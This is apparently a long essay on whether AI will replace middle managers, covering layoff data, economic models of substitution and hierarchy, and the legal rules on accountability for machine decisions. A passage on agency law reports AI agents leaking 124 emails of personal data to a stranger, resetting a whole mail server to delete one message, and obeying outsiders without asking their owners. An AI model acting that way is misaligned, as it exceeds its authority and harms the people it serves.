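In a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. The share of companies that made such cuts may differ, because large companies have more layers to trim and more employees to report it. A company that removed one regional manager may also count the same as one that removed a thousand. Sharon Goldman, who reports the figure, considers the trend far from mainstream, with the biggest changes at technology companies.

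More cuts may follow. In the Conference Board's survey, 38% of leaders expected AI to reduce the number of middle managers and 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders. Only 4% expected cuts among top executives. Leaders have a reason to find the jobs below them easier to replace than their own, though their forecasts may still be sound.

Layoff counts suggest a much smaller effect. Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers ordinarily lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. Block's 4,000 layoffs alone would be about 2% of the AI-attributed total.

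Such a count depends on the reasons companies give for their cuts. Sataua notes that some have faced accusations of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they made for other reasons. A company may prefer to credit new technology rather than admit that it hired too many people. The count can also miss cuts in which AI played a part. Block's notice in November mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI, so a count could include its February cuts and miss the later ones, even if AI had the same part in both.

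Layoff figures also don't count the people companies never hire. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the rest of the gap is jobs that the trend predicted but employers never created. The researchers attribute the gap to hiring that didn't happen and name AI as a possible cause. If they are right about hiring, AI could be reducing the number of managers without any company announcing a cut, because companies don't replace those who retire.

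But a pre-pandemic trend reflects a decade of very low interest rates, and the timing of the decline in developer hiring fits several causes. American vacancies for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 at more than twice their pre-pandemic level, and by the end of 2023 they were below it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and no model could do a programmer's job until well after the slump. Higher borrowing costs and earlier overhiring are more plausible causes of that first fall than AI, though AI may be part of the reason hiring has stayed weak since.

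The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 9.9 million people in management occupations in May 2022 and about 10.5 million a year later, while vacancies for developers were collapsing. The comparison is loose because the Bureau's count includes people who run restaurants and building sites, and has no separate category for software product managers. Vacancies also change faster than employment, since a company can withdraw an advertisement in a day. A better test would compare similar companies that adopted AI agents at different times, to see whether the early adopters stopped hiring product owners and managers sooner.

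### Forecasts and what came of them

The best-known prediction that computers would thin out middle management dates from 1958, when Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published *Management in the 1980's* in the *Harvard Business Review*. The article also introduced the term "information technology". They expected computers to let top executives take back decisions they had delegated. Fixed rules would govern much of middle managers' work, and many of their jobs would lose status and pay. A smaller group of middle managers would move up into the top team.

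Computers did take over many routine decisions, such as when to reorder stock. Yet *The End of Bureaucracy*, a 2018 article by Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini, reports that the number of managers and administrators in the American workforce more than doubled after 1983, while employment in other occupations grew by 44%. Leavitt and Whisler were more accurate about structure. *The Flattening Firm*, a study of more than 300 large American companies by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, found that the number of levels between chief executives and division heads fell from the mid-1980s. The total number of managers can grow even when companies cut layers, because the number of companies grows and they find new things to manage.

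Leaders of AI companies have made bolder forecasts with shorter timelines. *Don't Go Quietly Into the AI Night* (Cohen, 2026) collects several, including a warning by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. By February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, was predicting widespread displacement of white-collar workers within a year to 18 months. Dorsey predicted in the same month that most companies would make changes like Block's within a year.

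| Forecast | Made | Due | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler: computers shrink and downgrade middle management | 1958 | 1980s | Fewer layers in large companies, but many more managers overall |
| Lee: AI displaces about 40% of the world's jobs | 2019 | 2034 | Lee now considers 40% very conservative |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2025 | 2030 | US white-collar jobs at all levels down about 700,000 since April 2023 |
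| Suleyman: widespread white-collar displacement | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Best models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for its own staff's work |
| Dorsey: most companies restructure as Block did | February 2026 | February 2027 | 38% of surveyed leaders expect fewer middle managers |

Only the 1958 forecast has passed its deadline. Dorsey's looks likely to fail, since most companies would have to make deep cuts within three months. For Suleyman's to come true, white-collar job losses would have to speed up greatly by next summer. Amodei set a later deadline and wrote about what AI could do, so he would not strictly be wrong even if few jobs were lost by 2030.

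In July 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that customer support jobs were "totally, totally gone", but he gave no date. Sixteen months later, Block dismissed people who were still working in customer operations.

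## An economic model of when a firm replaces a manager

Dorsey set a deadline for other companies to follow Block, but he didn't explain how a company could tell whether replacing a particular manager would pay. Banerjee, an AI researcher and consultant, and Singh, a mathematician at the Chennai Mathematical Institute, offer a formula for this in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026). The substitution claim assumes that firms put an AI in a role when it costs less than paying a person. Banerjee and Singh's formula builds on this premise by counting the risk of mistakes as a cost for both the AI and the person.

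### The substitution condition

The firm in the model is a pyramid with D layers of managers above its line workers. It can fill any job with a person or an AI agent. In slightly simplified notation, the main quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C and C′ | Yearly cost of the person and of the AI |
| R and R′ | Risk that the person and the AI bring, in money |
| λ | How heavily the firm weighs risk |
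| μ and μ′ | The person's skill and the AI's capability |
| Δ and Δ′ | Extra cost of one more unit of skill or capability |
| T and n | Cost of training the AI, and the number of jobs it fills |
| M | Yearly cost of running the AI in one job |

The AI replaces the person when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

Banerjee and Singh call this the Human-AI Substitution Principle. The AI's risk, R′, is a weighted sum of the risks of making errors, breaking laws or regulations, and losing people's trust. If the AI saves $50,000 a year in pay but its weighted risk is $60,000 higher than the manager's, the firm keeps the manager.

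In the proof, when the firm moves a small share of a task from the person to the AI, its total changes by that share multiplied by the difference between the two sums. The difference is the same for the first 1% of the task as for the last, so if moving a little saves money, moving everything saves the most. This assumes that costs and risks add up, with no benefit from people and AI working together. It also makes replacement sudden, because nothing changes until the AI's total falls below the person's, and then the whole job moves at once. Banerjee and Singh accept that the change could be gradual if costs combined in a more complex way.

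### Why skill, scale and depth matter

The condition itself favours neither side. AI gets its advantage from the way the model builds up the two costs. For a line worker, they are

C = base wage + ½ × Δ × D × μ

C′ = T/n + M + ½ × Δ′ × D × μ′

The main assumption, which Banerjee and Singh call the cost asymmetry, is that Δ′ is no larger than Δ. People become more expensive as they become more skilled, because skill takes years to acquire, while a trained AI system costs little to copy. For a job that needs the same level of ability from either, subtracting one cost from the other gives

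C − C′ = (base wage − T/n − M) + ½ × D × (Δ − Δ′) × μ

If Δ is larger than Δ′, the saving from using AI grows with the skill the job requires, so expertise can make a person more likely to lose the job. Depth multiplies this effect, because the model assumes that firms with more layers pay more for each unit of skill. Scale also matters, because the training cost T is divided among the n jobs the AI fills, which makes it T/n per job.

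Banerjee and Singh illustrate this with an invented advisory firm of 341 people, including 256 analysts. An analyst costs $94,000 a year plus $7,500 for risk. Training an AI to do the work costs $500,000, or about $1,950 per analyst. Running it at the required capability adds $9,000 per analyst, and risk adds $30,000. The total is about $41,000 per analyst, so the firm replaces them. If the firm had only one analyst, the same system would cost more than half a million dollars. The AI is cheaper once it replaces more than eight analysts.

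The firm should therefore have somewhat less reason to replace its senior managers, since it has only four of them, compared with 256 analysts. Training a separate system for those four would cost $125,000 per manager. But a developer selling the same system to hundreds of firms could spread the cost as widely as it does for coding models.

The model calculates a manager's cost by multiplying the line worker's cost by a fixed factor for each level of management. This factor is no larger for AI than for people, so the gap between the human cost and the lower AI cost widens towards the top of the firm.

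### An illustrative manager

A simpler example with invented figures shows how pay and risk trade off. A manager costs $180,000 a year and makes 500 decisions, of which four (0.8%) are wrong. An AI would cost $30,000. The firm weighs risk at its average cost, so λ is 1.

If each error costs $10,000, the manager's errors cost $40,000 and she costs the firm $220,000 in all. The AI can make 19 errors before it costs as much, so it breaks even at an error rate of 3.8%. If each error costs $100,000, the manager's total is $580,000 and the AI breaks even at 5.5 errors, or 1.1%. In general,

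break-even rate = manager's error rate + saving in pay ÷ (decisions × cost of an error)

When errors cost little, the firm gains from replacing the manager even if the AI makes many more of them. As the cost of an error rises, the highest AI error rate at which the firm still gains falls towards the manager's own 0.8%. At $1 million an error, it is 0.83%.

The allowance never falls below 0.8% as long as the AI's errors cost the same as the manager's, but the costs may differ. Banerjee and Singh cite experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperformed human judgement. If customers' reactions made each of the AI's errors cost $200,000 while each of the manager's cost $100,000, the AI's error rate would have to fall to 0.55%, well below hers.

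Now suppose the AI gets 2% of decisions wrong, or ten a year. The firm can hire a reviewer for $60,000 a year, or $120 per decision, who catches 70% of the errors.

| Who decides | Total if an error costs $10,000 | Total if an error costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | $220,000 | $580,000 |
| AI alone | $130,000 | $1,030,000 |
| AI with reviewer | $120,000 | $390,000 |

Review is worth paying for when it costs less than the errors it prevents. When errors are cheap, the reviewer prevents $70,000 of losses, barely more than her fee. If they are expensive, the AI alone costs nearly twice as much as the manager, but the AI and reviewer together cost a third less than the manager. The firm would then use the AI only with a reviewer. She would need to catch only 51% of the errors for the AI and her review to cost no more than the manager.

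Better AI weakens the case for review. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, the reviewer would prevent only $35,000 worth of the cheaper errors, and the firm would dismiss her. With the expensive errors, the firm would dismiss her at an error rate of about 0.17%. She might also catch a smaller share of errors as they became rarer. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Bastani and Cachon showing that it can cost more to keep reviewers vigilant when the AI errs less often.

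### Middle managers and mixed organisations

Banerjee and Singh find that middle managers may be the most likely to lose their jobs to AI. They multiply the yearly saving from replacing a person at each level by a score for how feasible the replacement is. The figures for their advisory firm are:

| Level | Saving per person | Feasibility | Saving × feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $173,700 | 0.25 | $43,400 |
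| Senior managers | $131,600 | 0.55 | $72,400 |
| Managers | $103,900 | 1.00 | $103,900 |
| Junior managers | $82,300 | 0.80 | $65,800 |
| Analysts | $60,600 | 0.50 | $30,300 |

The proof assumes that, moving down from the top of the hierarchy, feasibility at first rises faster than the saving falls, and below some level it no longer does. Banerjee and Singh call this a single crossing. The assumption directly implies that replacement is most likely in the middle. Nothing in the model makes the assumption true, and the feasibility scores are invented. If the chief executive's score were 0.60 instead of 0.25, the chief executive would be the most likely to be replaced.

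The savings also depend heavily on the assumed pay premium. Banerjee and Singh describe the premium in this example as roughly 10% per level, but their formula multiplies this by the number of layers, so each level costs 40% more than the one below. If the premium were 10% and everything else stayed the same, replacing the senior managers or the chief executive would lose money, and junior managers would be the most exposed to replacement.

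The example also counts accountability twice. The savings already subtract a risk penalty for AI that rises from $30,000 for an analyst to $180,000 for the chief executive, because senior decisions expose the firm to more legal and reputational harm. The feasibility scores are then lower for senior jobs for the same reasons. Without those scores, the chief executive would be the most profitable person to replace, even after the risk penalty.

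The result that AI flattens hierarchies depends on another assumption, the layer-redundancy condition, under which the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs once AI makes senior coordination cheaper. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Wider spans follow by arithmetic, since fewer layers must reach the same number of analysts. If each manager directs four people, four layers reach 256 analysts. With three layers, each manager must direct more than six people to reach that number.

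The basic model gives the whole task to whichever agent is cheapest. People and AI share a task only if they cost exactly the same or if some rule or limit, such as a legal minimum of human involvement, prevents the firm from using the cheapest agent alone. A firm with many tasks can also use both by giving the riskier tasks to people. Banerjee and Singh present this as a way for mixed firms to arise without regulation, but their theorem covers a single task, so the many-task case is a plausible extension of it.

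### Accountability as a price or as a constraint

Banerjee and Singh agree with Lee that nobody can punish an AI, but treat this as one more reason AI is expensive in some jobs. They think a firm should weigh accountability along with its other costs when it decides how to organise itself. A firm can reduce the expense by making its AI easier to audit, settling with regulators who is liable, and being open with the public.

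In the illustrative example with $100,000 errors, suppose the firm values having a manager who answers for her decisions at $250,000 a year. If that amount is added to the cost of the AI and its reviewer, they cost $640,000 against her $580,000, so the firm keeps her. If the AI's error rate then falls from 2% to 0.4%, they cost $400,000 and the firm replaces her, even though she is as accountable as before. Someone who holds the strong form of the chain-of-command argument would say the firm was wrong to replace her, because no saving justifies having nobody exercise judgement at that point.

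The two views can lead to the same decision. In this example, even an AI that never erred could save only $550,000, so a firm that valued the manager's accountability at more than that would never replace her. The views still differ on whether a cheaper or better AI could ever be a reason to replace her.

One argument for refusing to set a price is that the firm counts only its own losses. If the payroll firm's mistake leads restaurants to underpay tax, and they neither sue nor change supplier, the mistake costs the firm nothing, so the formula leaves it out. A price that included harm to outsiders would partly answer this objection, but it would not satisfy people who think anyone harmed is owed an explanation from someone who actually considered their case.

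But no firm follows the strong form completely. The payroll firm doesn't pay anyone to review every small choice the engineer makes, such as how to handle the waiter at two branches, because the time would cost more than the mistakes. People who refuse to put a price on a manager's judgement will usually put one on decisions further down, and they need to explain which decisions can be priced and which can't.

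The model can also include accountability as a rule that people must do at least a certain share of the work. Banerjee and Singh show that if AI is cheaper, the firm will use people for exactly that share, because it could save money by giving any human work above the minimum to the AI.

If supporters of the chain of command secure a rule that a person must approve each of the 500 decisions, a firm can comply most cheaply by hiring someone who spends five minutes on each, about 42 hours a year. That person may have the nominal responsibility that Nguyen and colleagues describe. To ensure judgement, the rule would also have to specify what the person must know and how long she must have to decide.

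### What managers are for

Banerjee and Singh's cost formulas don't explain why a firm has managers. In them, extra layers only add costs, and the cheapest agent for a task is usually a line worker. The economist Luis Garicano gave an explanation in 2000. Problems differ in difficulty, and teaching everyone to solve all of them would be too expensive, so workers handle the easy ones and pass the hard ones up to experts.

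In the version that Xu and colleagues use, an expert's span of control is

span = 1 ÷ (share of problems passed up × expert's time per problem)

where the unit of time is how long a worker spends on one problem. If engineers solve 80% of problems alone, and helping with each of the others takes half a unit, one expert can support ten engineers. If they learn to solve 90%, the expert can support twenty. The firm chooses how knowledgeable its workers should be by weighing their higher wages against the experts' time.

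Xu and colleagues add generative AI that makes confident mistakes, which only someone with the relevant knowledge can spot. They assume the firm has a person check all the AI's work, because an undetected error could cost far more than the task is worth. They therefore treat human checking as a constraint, though their reason is economic.

The results depend on where the firm uses the AI. Suppose the AI takes over the workers' easiest tasks and gets 20% of them wrong. With the values Xu and colleagues use in one illustration, a firm that began with 100 workers and 30 experts would have about 87 workers and 27 experts once the AI did the easiest 30% of tasks, and 60 workers and five experts once it did the easiest 90%. The span narrows slightly, from 3.4 to 3.3, then widens to 12. The remaining workers must know more than before because they have to check the AI.

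If the AI instead answers workers' questions in place of the experts, the firm can hire less knowledgeable workers, but they need help more often, and experts must check the AI's answers. With the values from another of the paper's illustrations and the same 20% error rate, a firm with 28 experts per 100 workers would need about 45 when the AI first became worth adopting. That number falls as the AI learns to answer more questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that firms that flatten their hierarchies too early may run short of people to handle exceptions and check quality.

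They report that spans first narrow and then widen no matter where the firm uses the AI. In their formulas, however, the early narrowing depends on what share of their problems workers originally solved alone. When AI takes over workers' tasks, spans narrow at first only if workers solved fewer than half. When AI helps workers with harder problems or speeds up the experts, spans narrow at first only if workers solved more than half.

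*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) applies Garicano's idea to a whole economy, in which people choose between routine work and helping others with hard problems. The helpers, called "solvers", correspond to managers. An autonomous AI can do either job, while a non-autonomous AI can only give advice.

In the model's main example, about 76% of people are workers and 24% are solvers before AI arrives. If an autonomous AI is about as knowledgeable as a middling worker, some workers become solvers, and at most 43% of people remain workers. The best solvers each supported about eight capable people before, but now oversee three or four AI agents, which need more help than those people did. If the AI is instead as knowledgeable as a solver, some solvers become workers. At most 15% of people remain solvers, and a solver who oversees AI agents can direct about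 thirteen of them.

| Model and use of AI | Human managers | Span of control |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Singh: AI cheaper after risk | Fewer layers, if the firm can remove one at no cost | Wider |
| Xu and colleagues: AI does workers' easier tasks | Slightly fewer, then far fewer | Can narrow, then widens |
| Xu and colleagues: AI answers workers' questions | More at first, then fewer | Narrows, then widens |
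| Ide and Talamàs: autonomous AI at a worker's level | More | Wider for the least expert, narrower for the most expert |
| Ide and Talamàs: autonomous AI at a manager's level | Fewer | Wider |

Ide and Talamàs find that a non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it advises them without competing for their work. Restricting AI to advice therefore spreads its benefits more evenly, but the economy produces less than it would with an autonomous AI.

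In the main model, everyone keeps a job because of the assumption that there is always more work than people and AI together can do. Without that assumption, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve. This version is close to the substitution claim.

Both models in Garicano's tradition describe a senior engineer better than a product owner. In these models, managers are useful because they can solve harder problems. A product owner may know less about the software than the engineers do, and decides which features the firm will pay for. Xu and colleagues say their predictions are sharpest where work can be verified as right or wrong, and few product decisions can be verified that way.

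### How reliable the estimates are

Banerjee and Singh's formula requires estimates of its terms, including the cost asymmetry, which is hard to estimate because skill and capability have no common unit. Banerjee and Singh suggest measuring skill by things like years of education and capability by benchmark scores, but the cost of another year of schooling can't be compared directly with the cost of another point on a test. They also cite the rapid fall in the price of running AI models. That means existing capability is getting cheaper, but extra capability could still be expensive at any given time. In the freelance tests described earlier, Fable 5 did much better than agents had the year before, but it also had a far larger computing budget.

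Banerjee and Singh reply that they assume the asymmetry and don't claim it is universal, and that their results hold only where it does. They add that they need AI's costs only to rise no faster than people's. In fact, their proofs about substitution, middle managers and mixed organisations don't use this assumption. It matters for their claim that skilled people are especially exposed, but it has little effect on the analysts in their advisory firm, because extra capability would have to cost more than two and a half times as much as extra skill for an analyst to be the cheaper choice.

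The risk estimate matters more. Banerjee and Singh assume the AI's risk is $20,000, which becomes $30,000 after weighting. If the risk were three times as large, the analyst and the AI would cost about the same. An estimate could easily be that far off when most of the risk comes from rare, very large losses.

Suppose the manager in this example makes a kind of decision that could cost the firm $10 million if it went wrong. The $150,000 a year that the AI saves in pay would cover one such error every 67 years. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the AI errs less often than that, the firm would need about 200 years, or 100,000 decisions, without an error.

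Banerjee and Singh suggest estimating AI's risk from test failures, audits and surveys of managers, and using insurance premiums as a guide to how heavily an industry weighs that risk. They acknowledge that the model is limited by treating risk as fixed. They also propose using the jobs a firm has already given to AI to infer how it weighs different risks. The inferred weights could help predict the firm's next decision, but they can't show that its earlier decisions were right, since almost any choice looks sensible under some set of weights.

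Two hundred firms using the same AI could together collect 200 years of experience in a single year. But developers replace their models within months, and copies of one model tend to have the same flaws, so a flaw that never appeared in the record could affect all 200 firms at once. The manager's record is no better as evidence, because the 20,000 decisions she makes over a forty-year career are too few to show how often she would make a $10 million mistake.

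## What the law requires of people when a machine decides

Banerjee and Singh assume that a firm pays for its AI's mistakes. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it should not have to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

### A chatbot's promise of a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the website, which gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price flights in both directions and applied for the discount on 17 November, but the airline would not pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot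 had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been just as strange if made about a human clerk, since employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers.

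To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and customers had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate. With interest and fees, the award came to C$812.02.

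Rivers did not ask whether any employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt therefore got the money without anyone having to identify a person who had exercised judgement.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the technology lawyer Barry Sookman calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling may extend that law even less than he suggests, because the chatbot may well have been repeating text that somebody at the airline had written. Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rulings by a small-claims tribunal also do not bind other courts.

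California has barred a similar defence by statute. According to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the statute seems to reject the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. A company can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame.

### An employee's carelessness and a machine's

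When an employee carelessly harms someone in the course of the job, the employer must pay even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). Rivers relied instead on the airline's own carelessness about its chatbot.

Because of this difference, replacing a person with a model could reduce what a firm owes for the same error. Suppose an adviser at the payroll firm carelessly gives a restaurant the wrong tax rate for tips. The firm is liable however well it trained him. If a thoroughly tested chatbot makes the same mistake, the restaurant has to show that the firm itself was careless, because a machine cannot be careless in the legal sense. The firm can argue that it took reasonable care, and the restaurant may get nothing. However, Rivers also wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its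 website, which suggests a stricter rule. A contract may also promise the customer a correct result regardless of how careful the firm was.

One remedy would be to treat the AI as an employee. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that this would work, because an employer is liable only for what employees do within the scope of their employment. American courts have treated drunkenness during working hours as within that scope for seamen but not for truck drivers. Judges look for human failings such as fatigue or personal motives, and an AI has none. But that could make the test easier to apply. If an AI has no personal motives, a court could treat everything it does at work as the firm's business.

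Employment falls under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent owes loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience to the person he acts for. Cheong and colleagues argue that current AI agents fail in all four duties. They cite one agent that handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data because a stranger called the request urgent, and another that reset an entire mail server to delete a single message. A third recognised that it should consult its owner before obeying someone else, but obeyed without asking, much as Seymour did with the forged board minutes.

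Cheong and colleagues' objection about care would still hold if models improved. A court can judge a human broker against other brokers, because licensing exams, past lawsuits and professional codes have established what a competent broker does. Nothing comparable exists for AI agents, and a judge cannot tell from a benchmark score whether an agent is competent enough. They also point out that an AI agent's developer, the company hosting it and the firm using it all shape its behaviour, so it is unclear whose agent it is.

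Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, finds more use for agency law in *Governing AI Agents*. He uses it, together with the economic theory of principals and agents, to identify the problems with delegating to an AI, which may know things the principal doesn't, have wide discretion, or serve somebody else's interests. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and whose reasoning nobody can interpret. He and Cheong's group therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

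The theory that programs are instruments of their users may be enough for a firm's dealings with outsiders, in which case nobody needs to decide whether an AI is an agent. Moffatt's case was decided much as this theory predicts. The theory is less helpful when the AI harms the firm itself. Cheong and colleagues cite an experiment with 23 models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their instructions favoured the sponsor. A firm could sue a human purchasing manager who did that for a secret commission. If a model did it, the firm would have to sue the developer, under a contract the developer probably wrote.

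Almost all of this scholarship is theoretical. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles on governing AI agents and classed only one as empirical.

### Directors and signatures

These rules determine who pays, and none of them requires a person to make the decision. Company law does require people, but mainly on the board. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, requires every board member to be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. But the board need not run the business itself, since the business may be managed "under the direction of" the board. The statute has no explicit rule that the officers below the board must be human.

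The same statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It does not mention software. If an AI replaced the finance chief and gave the board a false report, the directors would have to persuade a court that the report counted as a company record or fell into another protected category. Until courts settle this, directors have a reason to receive the model's reports through a human officer, even if the officer adds nothing to the model's judgement.

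In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires only one director to be a natural person, and its official notes explain that the others may be companies. Parliament has since passed a rule that every director must be human, subject to exceptions, but by August 2026 the government had brought it into force only for limited purposes. An AI cannot be a director even where a company can, because it is not a legal person. But legislators apparently had companies in mind when they wrote these rules, so the rules are weak evidence of whether lawmakers trust a machine's judgement.

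The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its provisions in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title require a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* forbids them to let anyone else sign under a power of attorney.

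Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules personally faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years.

But the certificate covers only what the officer knows. A finance chief who does not know that a model has recorded next year's sales in this year's accounts has not committed this crime. Congress partly closed this gap by making the officers certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch such errors. The officers therefore answer for the system of checking rather than for each entry, whether a clerk or a model makes the entries.

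### Named managers in British finance

Britain's financial regulators hold people further down the hierarchy responsible. The Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) describes a system introduced in 2016, in response to the financial crisis, to ensure that firms identify their senior decision-makers and that these people know what they are responsible for. Under *Performance of Regulated Activities*, a part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm breaks a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity, and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

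A manager can be at fault for a decision she never saw. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them sufficiently. A manager who installs an AI because its developer vouches for it could be in a similar position.

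It is still unclear how much checking is reasonable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that regulators have given no AI-specific guidance on this, and suggests looking to past cases about computer systems. Another law firm, HFW, reports in *AI in financial services* that a parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain how senior managers would answer for harm caused through AI.

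The FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI would affect consumer finance. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) predicts that firms and customers will delegate more decisions to AI. It describes five roles for the human as the AI becomes more autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer only monitors an AI that carries out its own decisions.

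Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review describes the senior managers' rules as robust for the first three roles. That assessment leaves out approvers and observers, the roles people would have if models took over most of a manager's work. The law firm Freshfields interprets the review as predicting that pressure on the rules will grow as AI moves people into those roles. Yet nobody who responded to the review argued for changing how the rules assign accountability. An observer who cannot follow the AI's decisions could still take reasonable steps by testing it, limiting what it may do and stopping it when the results look wrong.

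### Decisions about individuals in Europe

The European Union's rules depend more on how a decision affects people than on the rank of whoever makes it. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. In these cases, a human may become involved only after the automated decision, and only if someone asks.

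The word "solely" seems to let a firm avoid the rule by having an employee press the final button. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

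If the court had accepted this, she would have had nobody to question, because the bureau would have made no decision and the lender's decision would not have been automated. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so although the lender formally decided on the loan, SCHUFA's formula largely determined the outcome.

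Courts have applied the same thinking to dismissals. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to remove several drivers for suspected fraud. A newer EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss people who find work through apps such as Uber's. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Britain, by contrast, passed an act in 2025 that allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

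Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are trusting the output too readily, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

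High-risk uses include hiring, promoting and dismissing staff, monitoring their performance, and allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. This covers much of what managers do. EU law would require a trained human overseer for an agent like Luna, which hires shop workers, but not for a model that only chose which features the payroll firm should build.

The duties about human oversight do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them from August 2026.

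| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| No use of certain practices, such as inferring workers' emotions in most workplaces | February 2025 |
| Developers of general-purpose models must document them | August 2025 |
| People must learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |
| Human oversight in hiring, staff management, credit and similar uses | December 2027 |
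| Human oversight of AI built into products that already have safety rules | August 2028 |

A European firm that replaces its managers with AI today must follow the data protection rules on automated decisions, but not yet the AI Act's more detailed rules on who supervises the machine.

### How much of the chain the rules cover

The rules support the two weaker versions of the chain-of-command argument, which call for a person at the top and people at certain decisions. They do not support the version that calls for a person at every link.

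| Rule | Where it requires a person | Version it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | Every seat on the board | At the top |
| British company law | At least one seat on the board | At the top |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Certification of a listed company's accounts | At the top, for one decision |
| British senior managers' rules | Senior responsibility for regulated activities | At the top and somewhat below |
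| Article 22 of the data protection regulation | Significant decisions about individuals, with exceptions | At certain decisions |
| Platform work directive | Suspensions and dismissals | At certain decisions |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversight of high-risk uses | At certain decisions |

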